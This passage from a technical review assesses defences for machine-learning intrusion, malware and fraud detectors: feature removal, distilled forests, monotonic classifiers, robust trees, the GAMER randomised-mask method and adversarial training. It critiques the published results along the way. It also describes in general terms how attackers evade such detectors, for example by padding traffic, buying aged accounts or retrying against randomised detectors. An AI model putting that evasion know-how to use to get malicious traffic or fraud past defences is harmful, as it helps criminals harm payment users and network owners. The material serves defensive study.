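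McCarthy and colleagues' claim of no loss on clean data is also doubtful. They don't say how many features remained, and the one reduced set they list in full has 20 features and a clean accuracy of about 85%, down from 100%. They picked that set by a different ranking, so it may not be the set that produced the 78.63%. But they also report that FGSM at ε = 0.10 stopped doing damage only when about 20 features were left, and that at ε = 0.15 it still did damage with 20.

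Their rule for choosing features has little to do with which ones an attacker controls. Standard FGSM moves every feature by the same ε, so the differences they ranked probably reflect details such as clipping at the ends of a feature's range. The 20 listed features still include the source port and the number and length of packets sent, all of which an attacker sets. Part of the gain may also come from having fewer features, since FGSM's small shifts then add up to a smaller total change.

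Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that removing the features their attack changes made a detector much less accurate on unaltered traffic. This experiment is separate from the test of three detectors in which feature removal had a recovery share of 87%, though the data and the attack are similar. The detector is a random forest that detects botnets, networks of infected machines that a criminal commands remotely. The researchers removed four features: duration, outgoing bytes, incoming bytes and total packets. Precision fell from 0.977 to 0.850 and recall from 0.968 to 0.897. For every 1,000 malicious flows, that means about 159 false alarms instead of 22, and 103 missed flows instead of 32. The researchers call the false positives unacceptable.

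Part of the difference between the two studies comes from their data. The DDoS floods were easy to recognize, and CICIDS2017 has more than 70 features, many of them near-duplicates, so a classifier that loses some can use others instead. The forest had only 20 features, and ordinary flows outnumbered botnet flows by 20 to 1 in its training data. If the test data had the same mix, the forest without the four features wrongly flagged about 0.8% of ordinary flows. In a half-and-half mix like the DDoS data, the same false-positive rate would leave precision at about 99%.

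The choice of features probably explains much of the rest. Apruzzese and colleagues removed the features the attacker could change, and the detector happened to rely heavily on them. Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues (2022), in *TAD*, give this reliance as the reason removal tends to raise false alarms. So the DDoS study is poor evidence that a defender can give up controllable features without making the detector worse.

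Apruzzese and colleagues tested removal only on clean traffic because they assumed an attack cannot work through removed features. This may overstate the protection, because five of the forest's other features, including bytes per second and packets per second, depend on the four they removed. Their own attack updates such features to keep each flow consistent, so if the five stayed in the detector, padding a flow would still change its input. A defender who removes a feature also has to remove everything computed from it, which further reduces performance on clean traffic.

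*Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) proposes a more careful way to choose which features to delete. The defender simulates an attack on the traffic itself, measures how close each feature gets to the value the attacker wants, and deletes the features that get closest. Unlike the FGSM ranking, this method counts only feature changes that altered traffic can produce.

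### Distilling a random forest

Apruzzese and colleagues kept all the features and tried to make the forest less sensitive to them. They adapted *distillation*, a defence for neural networks in which a second model learns from the first model's confidence scores rather than from yes-or-no labels.

They first trained an ordinary forest of 894 trees, the *Condenser*, and recorded the share of its trees that voted "malicious" for each flow. If 69% of the trees vote that way, the flow's new label is 0.69. A second forest of 1,352 trees, the *Receiver*, then learned to predict these shares. The Receiver is the detector and flags a flow when its prediction rounds to 1. They hoped graded labels would produce less abrupt boundaries, which a small change is less likely to cross.

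The test used CTU-13, a set of over 20 million flows captured at the Czech Technical University, with a separate detector for each of six botnet families. The attacker controls both the infected machine and the server that commands it, so it can pad traffic in both directions. The researchers increased the four features in all 15 possible combinations, each in nine steps, from one unit up to 120 seconds, 1,024 bytes and 100 packets. This produced 810 sets of altered flows across the six families. For comparison, they retrained the original forest with 10% of the altered flows added to its training data.

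| Detector | Clean recall | Recall under attack | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forest | 96.8% | 25.7% | n/a |
| Retrained on altered flows | 97.0% | 49.9% | 34% |
| Distilled | 97.5% | 51.5% | 36% |
| Four features removed | 89.7% | not tested | n/a |

Distillation restored about a third of the lost detection, but the distilled forest still missed nearly half of the altered flows. It did better than the original forest on 759 of the 810 sets. The gap was widest for large changes. At the two biggest steps, the distilled forest caught close to 50% of flows and the original about 15%. Distillation did not reduce performance on clean data, where precision rose slightly, from 0.977 to 0.980. Training took 87 seconds on average, compared with 32 for the original forest.

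Distillation's lead over retraining is under two points, and the comparison is imperfect. The retrained forest was tested on the same sets that had supplied its extra training examples, which should have helped it. The Condenser was trained on all the malicious flows, including those later used to test the Receiver. The researchers also did not train a forest with the Receiver's size and settings on the ordinary labels, so some of the gain may not come from distillation.

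A bigger worry is that the distilled forest may not withstand a determined attacker. Debicha and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner showed that distilled neural networks resist targeted attacks no better than unprotected ones, and they consider it unclear whether distilled forests are any safer against strong attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues had dismissed the Carlini-Wagner result as unrealistic because they thought the attack required complete control of the detector, but it requires only knowledge of the model, much of which an attacker can get from a substitute model. Their own attack added fixed amounts chosen in advance and did not use the detector's answers. An attacker who tried several combinations and kept whichever worked would do better than the average in the table, so 36% is probably optimistic.

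### Monotonic classifiers

Padding works because an ordinary detector counts some kinds of activity as evidence of innocence. A *monotonic* classifier does not. Raising a feature can never lower its malicious score:

if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where x ≤ x′ means that no feature is smaller in x′ than in x.

An invented detector scores an hour of one machine's traffic to a company's servers using three features: failed logins, ports tried, and megabytes of normal web traffic. The ordinary version has learned the weights 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3. The third weight is negative because legitimate users browse much more than password-guessing programs do. The monotonic version cannot use negative weights, so its third weight is 0. Both versions flag anything that scores above 2.

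| | Failed logins | Ports | Web traffic | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 6 | 2 | 1 MB | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Attack with padding | 6 | 2 | 7 MB | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Forgetful employee | 4 | 1 | 10 MB | −0.6 | 2.4 |

Adding six megabytes of pointless browsing gets the attack past the ordinary detector but has no effect on the monotonic one. To evade the monotonic detector, the attacker would have to guess fewer passwords or try fewer ports. Microsoft similarly says that adding clean features does not help an attacker evade its monotonic malware models, and that the attacker has to remove malicious features instead.

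However, the monotonic detector raises a false alarm on the employee in the last row because it cannot take the ten megabytes of normal work into account. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would clear the employee but also let through a smaller attack with three failed logins and two ports, which scores 2.3.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, measured this loss on Windows programs. Their data held 1.1 million programs and 5.7 million scans from VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus products. For each feature, they judged whether an attacker could easily switch it on, switch it off, do both or do neither. They dropped only the kinds of features that an attacker could change both ways or that would not fit the monotonic model, which left about 100,000 of 200,000 features. They reversed features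 that were easy to switch off and hard to switch on. For example, an attacker can strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program but can hardly obtain one, so their feature records that the signature is missing.

They then trained boosted trees with XGBoost, a widely used program that can enforce the constraint. Each time a tree splits on a feature, XGBoost limits the scores below the split so that the branch for lower feature values never gives the higher score. Averaged over five test dates, the ordinary classifier caught 74.6% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.9%, and the monotonic one caught 61.9% at 1.0%. The 13-point gap reflects both the loss of half the features and the constraint, and the reported results don't separate the two effects.

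Incer and colleagues also tried flagging a program if either classifier flags it. With both classifiers set to be stricter, the combination caught 73% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1.1%. The monotonic classifier accounts for 56%, which no easy modification can evade, but an attacker could evade detection for the remaining 17%. The researchers ran no attacks and relied on the monotonic classifier's guarantee. If an attacker can evade the ordinary classifier completely, which is roughly what they assume, the recovery share is 83% for the monotonic classifier and 75% for the combination. The combination seems better for a defender who expects only some attackers to adapt.

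The guarantee holds only for features that an attacker can push in just one direction. Intruders can usually add packets, bytes or delay more easily than they can reduce them, so totals fit well. Averages fit poorly because a handful of tiny packets lowers the mean packet size. A fraudster can move the amount and the hour of a payment in either direction, so a strictly monotonic detector would have to drop both. The number of payments on the card in 24 hours is a better fit because it is easier to raise than to lower. Running records also fit well. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to a program's activity log, where each new line can only raise the score.

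### Newer work on the cost of monotonicity

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that every robust classifier can be expressed as a monotonic one if the features are suitably processed. Other kinds of robust model would therefore have the same drawback as monotonic classifiers, although better features might reduce it. The paper proposes a framework, ERDALT, that learns the processing together with the classifier, so the defender does not have to design it all by hand.

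*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows more clearly how much a better choice of features can help. Its detector of malicious Android apps, MalSets, passes each of an app's features separately through a neural network with 200 output channels. It keeps the highest value in each channel, then adds up the channels using weights that cannot be negative, so adding features to an app can never lower the total. MalSets can also read features that did not exist when it was trained, whereas the usual fixed list of 10,000 features covers only about 27% of a typical app's features in the test period.

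Monotonicity also reduces accuracy more when the detector uses the fixed list. For 32% of the malware, some harmless app has every listed feature that the malware has, so a monotonic detector cannot flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app. The share drops to 3% when every feature is included.

Herzog and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from 30 later months, adding 400 newly labelled apps each month for retraining. In their strongest attack, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector chooses up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to insert into a malicious one. When the detectors weren't retrained on altered apps, this attack got every detected malicious app past LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, and an ordinary random forest, but none past the monotonic detectors. The next table covers a longer test in which the attacker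 altered every malicious app and the monthly retraining included the altered apps. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Detector | Clean F1 | F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 38.1% | 9.1% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Unconstrained version of MalSets | 48.1% | 36.7% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 38.4% |

For boosted trees, the constraint reduced clean F1 by 37% and recovered 51% of the loss caused by the attack. MalSets' clean F1 was 20% lower than its unconstrained version's but still matched ordinary LightGBM's. It recovered only 15% of the loss in this contest, because regular retraining had already repaired most of the damage to the unconstrained version. When the attacker also tried to keep altered apps out of the sample sent for labelling, the share recovered rose to 46%. A defender who can label and retrain every month therefore gains less from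 monotonicity than one would expect from the zero evasion rate.

The attacks only added features, so Herzog and colleagues do not show what happens when an attacker removes malicious ones without breaking the app.

### Conserved features

Attackers control some features that they cannot use for evasion, such as the destination port, which has to match the target's. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) calls such features *conserved* because changing one by itself would damage the malicious function.

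The paper studied detectors of malicious PDF files. For detectors that examine a file's structure, retraining on examples altered in feature space did not give adequate protection against EvadeML, an attack that produces working malicious files. Retraining them with a simulated attack that could not change the conserved features did make them resist EvadeML. They stayed robust even against other attacks that defeated the conserved features.

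This is probably because an unrestricted simulation trains the detector on unrealistic attacks. If the training examples include attacks with the destination port changed at will, the detector learns to rely less on the port, although no working attack would look like that. With the restriction, the detector can keep using its best evidence.

Conserved features, which an attack needs in order to work, are a reason to keep some of the features an attacker can set. A defender can look for them by changing one property of a working attack at a time and checking whether the attack still works. Payment fraud may have fewer conserved features. A thief has to extract money but can split €480 into six payments of €80, so the total spent on the card is closer to being conserved than the amount of any single payment.

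### Choosing tree splits that survive an attack

Besides removing features or imposing monotonicity, a defender can keep all the features and change how the trees grow. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of thresholds, such as "amount of €400 or more". Ordinary training picks the feature and threshold that best separate the classes in the training data. It doesn't account for how many frauds lie just above the threshold, where a small change would move them below it.

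Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, choose the split that is best after an attacker has done the worst. For feature j and threshold η they solve

max over (j, η) of min over I′ of S(j, η, I′)

where S scores the quality of the split and I′ is any version of the training points that the attacker could produce by moving each one by at most ε. Only the points within ε of the threshold can cross it, so the inner step comes down to deciding which side each of those should fall on.

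In an invented example of the effect, five legitimate payments are €50, €120, €200, €310 and €390, and five frauds are €420, €440, €450, €460 and €900. A common score for a split is *Gini impurity*, which is 2p(1 − p) for a group with a share p of frauds. It is 0 for a group of one class and 0.5 for an even mix. The tree averages it over the split's two groups, weighted by their size, and a lower average is better.

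Splitting at €400 separates the classes perfectly, with an impurity of 0. If a fraudster is willing to give up €70 of goods, all the frauds but the €900 one can drop below €400. The lower group then holds five legitimate payments and four frauds, so its impurity is 2 × 4/9 × 5/9 = 0.49. Because this group holds nine of the ten payments, the weighted average impurity is 0.9 × 0.49 = 0.44. This is the worst case, since moving fewer frauds would give a lower average.

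The tree could instead split on whether at least 1% of the shop's recent payments were fraudulent. Suppose this puts four frauds and one legitimate payment on one side, and one fraud and four legitimate payments on the other.

| Split | Impurity before attack | Impurity after attack | Frauds caught before | Frauds caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of €400 or more | 0 | 0.44 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
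| Shop's fraud share of 1% or more | 0.32 | 0.32 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Ordinary training chooses the amount, because 0 is less than 0.32, while robust training chooses the shop's record, because 0.32 is less than 0.44. The robust choice misses one fraud in five and raises one false alarm when nobody is attacking, but under attack it catches four frauds instead of one. In a similar ten-point example from Chen, Zhang and colleagues, the ordinary split is 80% accurate but falls to 0 in the worst case, while the robust split keeps 70%.

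Training has to find the worst-case placement of nearby points for every feature and threshold. If m points are near a threshold, there are 2ᵐ ways to place them on either side of it. That is too many to check, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues approximate the worst case. For Gini impurity, *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives a formula that directly calculates the most harmful number of points to move.

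Training also has to keep accounting for the attack as the tree grows. *Treant* (2019) divides the points at each split into those that always go left, those that always go right and those the attacker can send either way. It sends the last group down the more harmful branch. If the tree in the example had split on the amount, the four movable frauds would continue into the lower group, and later splits would have to detect them there.

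### Giving each feature its own cost

The worked example let the attacker change the amount but not the shop's record, and it changed only fraudulent transactions. The method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead scales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and allows the same change to all of them, up or down, for both legitimate and malicious inputs. This can steer training away from a feature that no fraudster can change.

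Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, replace the uniform budget with limits based on the defender's knowledge of each feature. The defender can rate the attacker's cost of increasing and of decreasing each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, and the training program converts these ratings into a permitted range for the feature. In their example with four data points, a tree trained for a uniform budget has an expected accuracy of 75% under attack, but a realistic attacker reduces it to 50%. A tree trained with the real costs remains 100% accurate.

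Their main test concerned malicious links posted on Twitter, where spammers can buy a new domain name for less than it costs to rent new servers. They trained 19 robust models under four families of cost assumptions, then attacked them with an exact search for the cheapest successful evasion, which can take up to an hour per example. Evading the best model cost 10.6 times as much as evading an ordinary one. Allowing the simulated attacker wider ranges generally reduced accuracy and raised false positives, and did not always make the model more robust, so a defender has to try several settings.

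The factor of 10.6 measures how much more an attacker must spend, in units that depend on the researchers' cost ratings. It is not a recovery share, because it does not measure how many malicious links the detector still catches. The increase could be enough to deter a spammer on thin margins, but a bank would still have to measure recall at the level of spending it expects from fraudsters.

Robust trees can fail badly when the attacker's real options differ from the ones assumed in training. Chen, Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Kantchelian and colleagues, who trained boosted trees to resist changes to a small number of features but found them easier to evade with small changes spread over many features. In their Android test, Herzog and colleagues included a forest built to withstand changes of limited size. Its clean F1 was 24.2%, against 38.3% for an ordinary random forest,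 and the attack that adds harmless code still let every malicious app it had detected evade it.

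## Randomising which features a fraud detector uses

A detector that drops a feature loses that feature's information on every payment, including the great majority that nobody has altered. *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, by Tan, Zhao and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, proposes a compromise called GAMER, which randomly uses each feature on some payments and ignores it on others. A fraudster may therefore pay to alter a feature that the detector ignores. Some of the researchers work at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, and they tested GAMER on real payments from a large online platform.

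Randomised detectors are an older idea. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) derives them from a game between attacker and defender, as the outcome where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) randomised both the training and the use of random forests for intrusion detection and spam filtering. GAMER also accounts for how hard each feature is to alter, and uses this to set the probability of using each feature.

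### The game over one feature

A fraudster has to spend money or time to alter a feature. One feature on the platform is the number of days since an account passed certification, which a fraudster can increase by keeping an account alive for months or buying an aged one. Tan and colleagues report that a six-month-old account sells for about $42 and a new one for about $21, so six months of false history cost about $21. When account prices rose, more than 60% of the platform's fraudsters stopped buying new accounts for this purpose.

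GAMER treats each feature as a separate game. The detector uses the feature with probability p and ignores it otherwise. The fraudster either pays C to alter it or leaves it alone. If the detector ignores the feature, altering it gains nothing. If the detector uses it, altering it raises the fraudster's expected takings by ΔU. On average, then, altering the feature earns

p · ΔU − C

The fraudster is indifferent when this is zero, which gives the detector's rule:

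p = min(1, C/ΔU)

If the detector uses the feature more often than p, the fraudster gains by altering it. When altering the feature costs more than it could bring in, p is 1 and the detector can always use it. Moving the invented €480 purchase from 02:40 to noon costs the fraudster nothing, so p is 0 and GAMER would drop the night flag.

### A worked example

Tan and colleagues illustrate the game with a single numerical feature. A detector that uses the feature misses 20.71% of frauds when the fraudster leaves it unchanged and 37.59% when they pay $4 to alter it. A detector that ignores the feature and relies on other evidence misses 25% in both cases. Each missed fraud earns the fraudster $50. The table gives the fraudster's average profit per attempt.

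| | Fraudster alters the feature | Fraudster leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Detector ignores the feature | 50 × 0.25 − 4 = $8.50 | 50 × 0.25 = $12.50 |
| Detector uses the feature | 50 × 0.3759 − 4 = $14.795 | 50 × 0.2071 = $10.355 |

The fraudster is indifferent when the two columns have the same average:

8.5(1 − p) + 14.795p = 12.5(1 − p) + 10.355p

This simplifies to 8.44p = 4, so p is about 0.474 and the fraudster's profit is about $11.48. The paper gives 0.4515 and $11.342, which do not follow from its table.

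If the detector always used the feature, the fraudster would alter it every time and make $14.795. Retraining the detector on altered payments only lowers the profit to $14.405. The paper doesn't compare randomising with the simplest alternative, deleting the feature. Deletion would lower the profit to $12.50, achieving about 70% of the reduction that randomising does.

The remaining dollar comes only from the fraudster's spending on alterations, which averages $1.02 and reduces the fraudster's profit. At the equilibrium, the fraudster alters the feature about a quarter of the time, and the detector misses 25% of frauds, the same as if it had deleted the feature. Because the game is zero-sum, the fraudster's spending counts as a gain for the bank, but a real bank would receive none of that money.

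A bank could do better by setting p slightly below 0.474. Altering the feature would then lose money, so a fraudster who understood the odds would stop altering it. The detector would miss about 23% of frauds, two percentage points fewer than with deletion. Randomising adds only those two points in this example, and the gain depends on fraudsters learning the odds.

### Pricing 302 features

The platform describes each payment with 302 features. Its security experts sorted these into high-, medium- and low-cost groups and chose one feature to represent each group. Every expert then estimated the cost of altering each of the three, relative to a profit of $100 from a successful evasion. The estimates averaged $81 for the high-cost feature, $72.25 for the medium-cost one and $42.25 for the low-cost one.

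Dividing these costs by 100 would give probabilities of 0.81, 0.72 and 0.42, but GAMER used their square roots, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.65. The square roots match an approximation that Tan and colleagues introduce for their simulated tests, in which the profit from altering one feature is ΔU = p · A, where A is the total profit from an evasion. Substituting this into p = C/ΔU gives p² = C/A, so a cost of $42.25 gives p = √(42.25/100) = 0.65.

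This seems to count the probability twice, because the game already multiplies ΔU by p. If altering a low-cost feature gains the fraudster $100 whenever the detector uses it, then at p = 0.65 the fraudster gains $65 on average for spending $42.25, so altering it is profitable.

Overestimating p is more dangerous than underestimating it, because using a feature too often encourages attackers to alter it. Using it too rarely wastes some information but still deters them. A cautious bank should therefore err towards low estimates of the attacker's costs. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* makes the same point about its own defence, which needs only a lower bound on those costs.

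To test how much errors in the costs matter, Tan and colleagues replaced the true costs with random ones on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 600,000 online payments. Even with perturbations of 300%, average F1 fell by only 6.5%. However, the random costs were not centred on the true ones. In the 20% test they ranged from zero to 0.69 times the true cost, so every estimate was too low. In the 300% test they averaged about five times the true cost. The errors were also independent across features, whereas experts who overlooked a cheap market in aged accounts would misjudge the costs of a whole group of features at once.

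A harder problem is the assumption that the 302 games are separate. A fraudster needs to get one payment through and will look for the cheapest way. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) analyses people who fake their inputs to a scoring system under a risk of audit. With linear scores and costs, their best plan is to fake only the feature that costs least per point of score, once the audit risk is included. Making one feature unattractive to fake can therefore push the fraudster to another. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* likewise reports that feature reduction has severe shortcomings when attackers pursue their own goals.

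Features also overlap. Suppose a payment's amount feeds three features: the amount itself and the account's average spending over 7 and 30 days. If GAMER uses each independently with probability 0.65, it hides all three only 0.35³, or 4%, of the time. In the other 96% of cases, the fraudster's single alteration reaches the detector through at least one feature. Masking related features as a group, with a single random draw, would fit the theory better.

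### Random masks and two models

To train a detector that can cope with missing features, GAMER draws a random *mask* at every training step. The mask is a list of ones and zeros in which the entry for feature i is one with probability pᵢ. GAMER multiplies the features by the mask, which sets the ignored features to zero, and then updates the model as usual. When the detector is in use, GAMER draws a new mask for each payment. For boosted trees, it trains many models, each with its own mask, and averages their scores. Training a neural network this way took 1.1 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 7.8 times for adversarial training with PGD.

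The result is a model called the *Selector*. Because it ignores useful features even when nobody has altered them, GAMER pairs it with an ordinary model that uses every feature, the *Completer*. The two combine as follows:

1. If the Completer flags a payment, GAMER flags it, on the grounds that no fraudster would pay to get caught.
2. Otherwise GAMER compares the two models' scores. If the gap is larger than, say, 95% of the gaps in the training data, GAMER treats the payment as altered and uses the Selector's answer.
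3. If the gap is smaller, the payment passes.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.35 and an altered payment scores 0.30 with the Completer and 0.75 with the Selector. The gap of 0.45 exceeds the cutoff, so the detector uses the Selector's score and flags the payment.

GAMER flags every payment the Completer flags, plus some others, so it can't produce fewer false alarms than the Completer alone. The platform handles about 110,000 payments a day, of which customers report 200 to 300 as fraudulent. A 5% cutoff would send up to about 5,500 ordinary payments a day to the Selector. Tan and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate, but if the Selector wrongly flagged one in ten of those payments, the platform would have about 550 extra false alarms a day, roughly two to three times the number of reported frauds.

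Their second theoretical argument is that using fewer features leaves fewer gaps in the training data for fraudsters to exploit. Suppose each training payment covers a region that spans a tenth of each feature's range. With one feature, that is a tenth of the possible values, but with three features it is a thousandth. The reasoning is sound, but it hardly applies to the platform's detector, because with probabilities from 0.65 to 0.9 the Selector still uses between 196 and 272 of the 302 features on average, far too many for the training data to cover. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) warn that feature selection may even make a classifier easier to evade.

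### Tests with simulated attacks

On IEEE-CIS, Tan and colleagues attacked a small neural network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes two refined versions of PGD. They also used Square Attack, a black-box attack that needs only the detector's scores. The perturbation budget was about 0.2 on normalised features.

| Detector | Clean F1 | F1 under AutoAttack | Recovery share | F1 under Square Attack | Recovery share |
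|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.830 | 0.032 | n/a | 0.045 | n/a |
| Trained on FGSM examples | 0.523 | 0.032 | 0% | 0.037 | −1% |
| Trained on PGD examples | 0.601 | 0.468 | 55% | 0.468 | 54% |
| GAMER | 0.801 | 0.636 | 76% | 0.731 | 87% |

GAMER restored about three quarters of the detection performance lost to AutoAttack. It lowered F1 on clean data by only 0.029, compared with 0.229 for PGD training. These are excellent results for a feature-space test, but the attacks did not account for how difficult or expensive each feature would be to alter, and many of the altered records may not represent possible payments.

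The attacks may also have been too weak. Each new mask changes the detector's gradient, so an attack that uses one mask at a time gets a noisy gradient. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, averages 20 gradients at each step when attacking randomised defences. Tested this way, one randomised image classifier had 26.3% accuracy under attack, compared with the 52.8% its developers had reported. Tan and colleagues do not mention averaging over masks.

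Even averaging may not be enough to test a randomised defence. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) tested a defence that randomly transforms images before classifying them. The defence's accuracy was 85.46% under AutoAttack with averaging, but only 6.34% under an attack designed for it. GAMER's masks are much simpler than those transformations, so a tester could average over them with little computation. The tester would also have to attack both models together, because a payment that lowers both scores creates no gap for GAMER to detect. Until someone runs such a test, 76% is best read as an upper estimate.

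Randomness also gives a fraudster a reason to try again. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that a detector that catches an input with probability p catches all of N independent attempts with probability pᴺ. If GAMER flags an altered payment under 80% of its masks, the chance that it stops five attempts in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

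The platform disables the accounts it catches, so an attacker needs a new one after each failed attempt. But five new accounts cost about $105, and the sample payment in the conference slides of Tan, Zhao and colleagues is a $5,000 transfer. The platform could remove the advantage of repeated attempts by keeping one secret mask for all similar payments. Lucas and colleagues fixed the random noise in three image defences in much the same way. Two were about as robust as before, while the third's accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67%.

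Tan and colleagues also simulated a fraudster who takes costs into account. They gave each feature a random cost between 1 and 31, limited the fraudster's total spending, and repeated each test 30 times. On IEEE-CIS with a limit of 100, F1 was 0.419 undefended, 0.565 with PGD training and 0.672 with GAMER. Since the clean F1 was 0.830, PGD training recovered 36% of the loss and GAMER recovered 62%. GAMER's lead was narrower on the European card payments that Fok and colleagues used, where it scored 0.869 with a limit of 500, compared with 0.832 for a detector trained on FGSM examples.

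GAMER had a considerable advantage in these simulations because it was given the fraudster's exact costs and spending limit, while the adversarially trained detectors were given neither. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data* describes a form of adversarial training that uses costs, which would have been a fairer comparison. Tan and colleagues cite the paper but did not test its method.

Taking each feature's cost into account, rather than using every feature half the time, raised GAMER's F1 by up to 16% on IEEE-CIS but by at most 1.7% on the card payments, so random masking alone achieved nearly the same F1 there. Accounting for cost also lowered the attack success rate by up to about 30% on both datasets.

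The tests also don't include a comparison with a detector that ignores the features a fraudster can change. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data* treats such a detector as the minimum that any defence must beat, since it is immune to the assumed attacks. On IEEE-CIS, the paper assumes that a fraudster can change only the card type, the email domain and the device. Blanking these features lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%. On a dataset of Twitter bots, blanking the changeable features lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, which left almost no room for a more sophisticated defence to do better.

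### The attack wave of January 2023

Few evasion defences have been tested on real evasion attempts. Tan and colleagues trained detectors on the platform's payments between businesses from 7 October to 26 November 2022 and tested them on payments from 28 November 2022 to 28 January 2023. Attacks rose sharply after 1 January, doubling the platform's loss rate for the month. Its risk-control staff concluded that fraudsters had found flaws in the detector then in use and were altering their payments to exploit them.

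Over the whole test period, GAMER raised the F1 of LightGBM from 0.534 to 0.666 and that of TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data, from 0.550 to 0.683. Adversarial training helped TabNet much less. Training with the Carlini-Wagner attack raised its F1 to 0.583, while training with PGD or FGSM lowered it. A recovery share can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody can know how the detectors would have scored in the same weeks without the attacks.

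GAMER's gains in these tests are about 24%, but the paper's abstract gives an average gain of 67.5%. That figure comes from comparing GAMER day by day with its own Completer, using LightGBM. The paper gives no formula, but averaging the daily percentage gains would explain the difference, because a small improvement on a day with a very low score is a large percentage gain. For example, if F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.66 on one day and from 0.20 to 0.45 on another, the gains would be 10% and 125%, which average 67.5%, but mean F1 would rise by only 39%. The 24% figure summarises the two months better. The abstract also presents the 67.5% as a gain over traditional defences, but the Completer has no defence. GAMER's gain over the best adversarially trained TabNet was 17%.

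The F1 scores probably overstate how well all the detectors work. The training data had two legitimate payments for every fraud, and the test data may well have had the same mix, though Tan and colleagues do not state it. The TabNet trained on FGSM examples had an area under the ROC curve of 0.554, barely better than guessing, but an F1 of 0.516. Flagging every payment would give a similar F1, 0.5, on data that are one-third fraud.

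If so, an F1 of 0.666 could mean that GAMER caught two thirds of frauds and wrongly flagged a sixth of legitimate payments. At the platform's real volume, GAMER would then raise about 18,000 false alarms a day while catching about 170 frauds. The platform would have to use a much stricter threshold, and the published results do not show how much fraud GAMER would catch at that threshold.

The fraudsters in this test were real and had adapted to the platform's old detector, but they had never encountered GAMER's masks. The January results are good evidence that GAMER holds up better than an ordinary detector when fraudsters change their behaviour, but much weaker evidence about fraudsters who have had time to study GAMER.

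### GAMER in use

The platform has since deployed GAMER. Tan and colleagues report that it raised fraudsters' estimated costs by about 20% and that daily attack attempts fell by 10% to 20%. This supports the central idea that fraudsters respond to costs, with a kind of evidence that laboratory tests cannot supply. But they do not explain how the platform estimated the costs, over what period attempts fell, or what happened on comparable platforms without GAMER, and attempts might have fallen anyway as the wave passed.

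According to the paper, regulatory data confirm that attackers moved to other payment platforms once this one became more expensive to attack. The platform succeeded in protecting its own customers, but partly at the expense of customers elsewhere, so total fraud may have fallen by much less than 10% to 20%. If every platform adopted GAMER, fraudsters would have no cheaper target and would have to pay the higher costs or give up. Results from one platform can't show how many would give up.

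## Adversarial training of intrusion detectors

Tan and colleagues compared GAMER with adversarial training, which keeps every feature and trains the detector to recognize altered malicious flows. Published results for intrusion detectors imply that adversarial training restores anywhere from about zero to about 100% of the detection lost to evasion. The share depends mostly on how closely the test attack resembles the one used in training.

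### The min-max objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that keep the average loss low on the training data. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, looks for parameters that keep the loss low after the worst permitted change to each input:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move and the outer minimum is the defender's reply. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large neural network, so training programs approximate it, usually with PGD. One round goes as follows:

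1. Take a small batch of labelled flows.
2. Run PGD against the detector in its current state to find a harmful change to each flow within S.
3. Compute the loss on the altered flows, usually together with the originals.
4. Adjust θ slightly to lower that loss.
5. Take the next batch and search again, because the old changes may no longer be the worst ones.

An invented detector shows what a round does. It scores flows on two features that run from 0 to 1, the shortness of the flow and the smallness of the server's replies:

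z = 1.5 × shortness + 0.5 × smallness − 1

A malicious flow with a value of 1 for both features has z = 1 and a score of 0.73, so the detector flags it. The attacker cannot control the replies but can hold the connection open, which cuts shortness to 0. This lowers z to −0.5 and the score to 0.38, so the detector does not flag the flow.

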